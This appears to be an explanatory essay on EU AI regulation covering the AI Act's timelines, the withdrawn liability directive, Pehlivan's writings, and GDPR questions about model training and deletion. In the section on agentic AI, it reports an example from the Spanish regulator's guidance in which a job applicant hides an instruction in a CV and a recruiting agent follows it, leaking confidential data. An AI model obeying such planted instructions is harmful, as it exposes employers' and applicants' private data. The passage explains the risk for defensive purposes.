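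The braking system is high-risk, but the carmaker has no direct duty to meet Articles 8 to 15 because motor-vehicle law is in Section B. Instead, the amendment in the European Commission's *Article 109* adds the instruction to Article 11 of the vehicle-safety regulation, under which the Commission adopts technical rules for automated vehicles. The carmaker must follow those rules, and the vehicle-approval authority checks whether it has.

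An emergency brake that assists a human driver is a harder case, because Article 11 covers only automated vehicles. The amendment in the European Commission's *Article 107* may cover it, but only when the Commission uses its power to update the list of technical rules that vehicles must meet. AI requirements could therefore apply to the brakes of a carmaker's self-driving model years before they apply to the brakes of its ordinary model.

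The dates are also easy to misread. Article 109 was originally due to apply from August 2026 and the high-risk classification from August 2027. Article 109 has instead applied since 27 July 2026, and the classification will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the 2028 date for high-risk AI in all Annex I products, without distinguishing lifts from cars. That date is a compliance deadline for lift manufacturers, but carmakers will have to comply by whatever date the Commission sets in its vehicle rules.

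The hiring tool is high-risk under Article 6(2) because recruitment is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, and no product law is involved. The exception for systems that pose no significant risk does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool that ranks candidates on their personal characteristics does. The provider will have to meet Articles 8 to 15 directly, and the employer will have its own duties as deployer. Both sets of duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027.

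The employer already has to support the AI literacy of the staff who use the tool, and the GDPR still applies. If the software company put the tool on the market in 2026, it may be able to keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Adding a button to the screen surely doesn't count, but replacing the model that ranks the candidates probably does. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, so many will eventually lose the exemption.

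The two products may also fall under different authorities. A 2026 Spanish government bill, summarised by Linklaters, would leave vehicles with their existing authorities. AI systems for employment would go largely to AESIA, the data protection authority or the judiciary's governing council, depending on the sector.

### The abandoned liability directive

In the companion volume, Pehlivan also wrote chapters on three articles of the proposed AI Liability Directive. According to the contents list in Pehlivan and colleagues, the articles cover transposition, entry into force and addressees. These chapters are behind a paywall too, so their arguments are not public, but the provisions are short and fairly standard.

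A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a result that member states must achieve by passing their own laws. Article 7 of the proposed directive gave them two years to pass those laws. Under Article 8, the directive would have entered into force twenty days after its publication, and Article 9 addressed it to the member states. A person harmed by an AI system would thus have had to wait for national legislation before relying on most of the new rules.

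The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Pehlivan's three chapters therefore explain how a law the EU never adopted would have taken effect.

The withdrawal matters more to the rejected job applicant than to someone injured by the self-driving car. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It lets the injured person claim compensation without proving that the carmaker was at fault. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. The applicant must rely on discrimination law, the GDPR or ordinary national fault rules, without the help in obtaining evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have provided.

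## Pehlivan on data protection and generative AI

Several months before the commentary came out, Pehlivan (2024) wrote "The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: An Introduction", a twelve-page article for his own journal, the *Global Privacy Law Review*. Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement in December 2023, but negotiators were still working on the wording, so he relied on press releases and reports about the deal, some of them not public. He acknowledges this reliance in the abstract, though the full article is behind a paywall.

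An early account was useful to companies that wanted to know what was coming. But readers can't check a claim based on an unpublished report, and anyone citing the article now should compare it with the Act. The article later became a chapter of the companion volume, which came out after the final text was available.

Pehlivan listed ChatGPT, generative AI and "foundation models", a common term for large general-purpose models, among the article's keywords. The abstract doesn't include his opinion of the rules for these models. The rules must have been hard to describe from press releases. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, ranks them among the most contentious subjects of the negotiation and thinks they could have derailed the deal up to the end. The uncertainty lasted until member states' representatives approved the text on 2 February 2024.

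### Has the Act become a worldwide model?

According to the abstract, the Act "is expected to become a model for AI governance worldwide", much as the GDPR influenced data protection law outside Europe. The abstract does not identify who expects this. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also thought the Act could become a global benchmark, provided that the EU enforced it effectively, cooperated with other countries and kept up with the technology.

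The GDPR sets a high bar for comparison. Future of Privacy Forum's *What to Expect in Global Privacy in 2025* (2025) describes the GDPR's influence on laws in California, Brazil, India and China, and across Africa.

The AI Act has had nothing like that effect so far. South Korea is probably the best evidence for the forecast. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that divided duties between the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. *How AI is Changing Data Protection*, a set of conference slides from 2026, lists California, Connecticut, New York, Texas and Utah as states that then passed AI laws, "encouraged by Colorado". It is hard to tell how much the EU influenced these laws.

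The US federal government has taken a different course. Its March 2026 cyber strategy promises to promote innovation and rapidly adopt AI agents. Linkomies (2025), in *Global DPAs take a close look at AI in Korea*, thought it was too early to know whether the states would influence federal policy.

Two years is little time to judge the forecast, and the GDPR had advantages that the AI Act lacks. It replaced a 1995 directive that other countries had been copying for years. Countries also have an incentive to copy the GDPR, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protection the Commission recognises as adequate. A country that copies the AI Act gets no comparable benefit, and it can't yet see how the high-risk rules work in practice because the EU has postponed them.

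The GDPR may be becoming a less stable model. IAPP's *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline* raises the concern that countries that spent a decade catching up with the GDPR will diverge from it again as the EU revises it.

The AI Act directly affects companies abroad, which is one reason Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, called it the second most important data privacy law. But a Californian company complying to sell in Europe doesn't show that California has adopted the European model. The forecast was about other countries' laws, and it looks too confident.

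### From blockchain to AI agents

Pehlivan had already written about whether another new technology, blockchain, could comply with the GDPR. A blockchain is a shared record, copied across many computers and designed so that nobody can change past entries unnoticed. This is hard to reconcile with the right to have personal data corrected or deleted. In *Blockchain and Data Protection* (2020), Pehlivan and Inés Isidro acknowledged warnings from European institutions and data protection authorities that the technology might be inherently unable to comply. They argued that compliance depends on a system's architecture, especially how it stores and processes personal data. According to the abstract, they concluded that blockchain is "not per se incompatible with the GDPR". Linklaters also lists a Spanish version from the same year.

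This seems right. A company can still delete customers' names if it keeps them in an ordinary database and puts only a reference on the blockchain, but probably not if it writes the names into the blockchain itself. But a case-by-case answer does little to help someone who has to choose a design.

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, has since done some of that technical work. In November 2024 it published *Prueba de concepto Blockchain y el derecho de supresión*, a 54-page study of how to delete data from a blockchain. The study found that designers had generally not built data protection into blockchain infrastructure from the start. Pehlivan and his colleague Elena Valín wrote a post about the study for Linklaters.

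Most of his public writing on AI and personal data is in such posts, which tell clients what Spanish authorities have done. In 2023 he and Valín covered the accuracy of training data, the use of biometrics to record working hours, and Spain's regulatory sandbox for AI. Linklaters' *Spain* (October 2023) reported that the sandbox would admit general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. It welcomed cooperation between regulators and companies, and repeated Pehlivan's old complaint that regulation struggles to keep up with technology.

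The most detailed post is Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*, from 24 February 2026. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using other software. A listing on the firm's site credits the post to Pehlivan alone, but such listings can omit co-authors. For example, one listing names only him for the 2023 post *Spanish guidance on AI*, while Linklaters' longer list also names Valín.

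Nearly all of the post reports the AEPD's guidance. Each time an agent calls an outside service, it may export personal data without the user or even the controller noticing. An agent's memory can build up data that nobody needs any more. Employees may also set up their own agents outside the company's controls.

The AEPD borrowed a "rule of 2" from cybersecurity to structure the risk analysis. Under this rule, a system is unacceptable without safeguards if it automatically processes information that nobody has checked, has access to sensitive information, and acts automatically. Suppose an employer's agent reads job applications, looks things up in personnel files and emails rejections. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, and the agent might follow it and send out confidential data. If a recruiter has to approve each email, the agent no longer acts entirely by itself.

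Passing this test doesn't establish that the agent's decisions are lawful. The employer must still consider Article 22 of the GDPR, on fully automated decisions, and tell applicants if the agent introduces new recipients of their data or new automated decisions.

The post's own conclusion is that companies should deploy agents "deliberately, not experimentally at the margins". Well-designed agents can protect privacy better than many traditional processes, but poor design can make existing weaknesses worse. The conclusion about blockchain is similar, that the technology is acceptable in principle and compliance depends on how a company builds and uses it. This is a natural position for a lawyer whose clients want to use the technology.

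On 6 November 2025, Pehlivan was also the guest at an hour-long online discussion of the GDPR and AI for members of the American Chamber of Commerce in Romania. The public notice, AmCham Romania's *#DataProtectionHour* (2025), gives the topic but not his arguments. In a journal editorial, Pehlivan introduced four articles on privacy as part of the "basic architecture of legal order". The opening pages discuss how early American privacy law responded to the camera, but they do not discuss AI.

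### Training on public web data

The AI Act doesn't settle whether a company may train a model on personal data from public websites. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the two exceptions to the GDPR in Article 2(7) are now Article 4a, on correcting bias, and Article 59, which lets certain public-interest projects in a sandbox reuse personal data. Neither covers ordinary commercial training, so the developer has to justify it under the GDPR.

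Boris Paal wrote the companion volume's chapter on this question, *AI-Training with Publicly Available Data in Accordance with the GDPR* (2025). The title suggests he thinks such training can be lawful. But the chapter is behind a paywall and has no public abstract, so it is unclear what conditions he sets.

Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets out the conditions for this in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer must pursue a legitimate interest and need the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

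A company training a chatbot on forum posts can easily meet the first condition. For the second, it must consider whether synthetic data would be enough. For the third, the Board recommends measures that reduce the harm, such as leaving out certain sources, deleting or anonymising data early and making it easier for people to exercise their rights. It also wants developers to avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that these include sites that use robots.txt, a file telling automated programs which pages to leave alone. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. The American privacy group EPIC urged the Board to go further.

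Lawyers disagree about which side the balance favours. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, points out that people's reasonable expectations count, and that most people who posted something online did not expect a company to train AI on it. In 2025, however, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled for Meta in summary proceedings. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

Sensitive data are a bigger obstacle, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice also reads the category broadly, to include data that could reveal someone's health, religion or ethnic origin. A forum post about a church picnic could qualify, and any large collection of web pages will contain many such posts.

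The Cologne court avoided this problem by inferring that the legislature can't have thought training on scraped data unlawful. It reasoned that the legislature knew generative AI needs huge amounts of such data and yet put no special permission for it in the AI Act. Hacker calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided", and he is supported by Article 2(7), which expressly leaves the GDPR intact. That makes the AI Act a poor basis for an unwritten exception to the GDPR, especially when the Act contains two written ones.

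The Board prefers a narrower approach, based on a 2019 case about search engines. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks this reasoning may also help a developer that collects some sensitive data incidentally, if it takes measures to keep such data out of the training set and to prevent their dissemination. It wants each case analysed separately. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can't easily remove one fact from a trained model the way a search engine can remove a link when someone complains.

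### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Companies sometimes want to use sensitive data to find out whether their systems discriminate. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed this only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

Article 4a replaced that paragraph in 2026, widening the permission and making it apply sooner. Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies, while the high-risk rules, including Article 10, have been postponed.

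In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the legislature to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final law requires strict necessity. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Stephan Geering, the privacy officer of the education-software company Blackboard, still thinks "the balance isn't quite right yet".

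An employer may now check its hiring tool for ethnic bias, but Article 4a doesn't oblige applicants to disclose their ethnic origin. Guessing it from their names would create new sensitive data, much of it wrong. The employer still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, because an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data does not replace one.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

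A language model consists of billions of numbers and doesn't store its training documents as files. But some models can reproduce passages they were trained on, including facts about real people. If the model itself contains personal data, a company that merely hosts a copy is processing that data, and people may have a right to have it corrected or deleted.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, but that the GDPR still applies to their training and output. The European Data Protection Board rejected such a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The developer has to show this with evidence, such as the results of attempted attacks.

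The Board's test is better suited to the technology, because models differ in how much they memorise. It is also harder to apply, because a model that passes today may fail when someone invents a better attack. The Board has since put more general guidance out for consultation, in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model which had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. Hacker sees the near impossibility of removing one item from a trained model as the underlying problem in both fields.

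Blockchain raises much the same difficulty with deletion, but a company can avoid it by keeping names off the blockchain, which still works without them. A developer can also filter names out of its training data, but a chatbot with no information about any living person would be much less useful.

### Pending guidelines and GDPR amendments

The Board and the Commission are drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia list planned topics including transparency, bias detection, automated decisions and responsibility along the supply chain. The guidelines may also let a company use one document for both the GDPR's assessment of risks to personal data and the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. In June 2026 Roccia expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year,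 but no draft seems to have appeared by early December.

The GDPR may change first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus covering data law. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, with safeguards and an unconditional right to opt out. Another provision would let developers process leftover sensitive data under certain conditions. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data and let companies justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

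The Board and the Supervisor opposed the new definition and saw no need for the clause on legitimate interests, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, another set of conference slides. Hacker supports an exception for sensitive data, since most commercial training in the EU is close to impossible without one. But he thinks the Commission's version is far too broad because it would cover operating AI systems as well as training models. A company could then use AI to analyse patients' health data even where the law would forbid the same analysis with ordinary software. He would limit the exception to what is strictly necessary to develop models in socially beneficial fields.

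The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the current definition of personal data but support the clause on AI and legitimate interests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this legal basis, so the clause would mainly give a contested practice a more secure legal footing. The privacy group noyb is much more critical and calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI*.

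None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.
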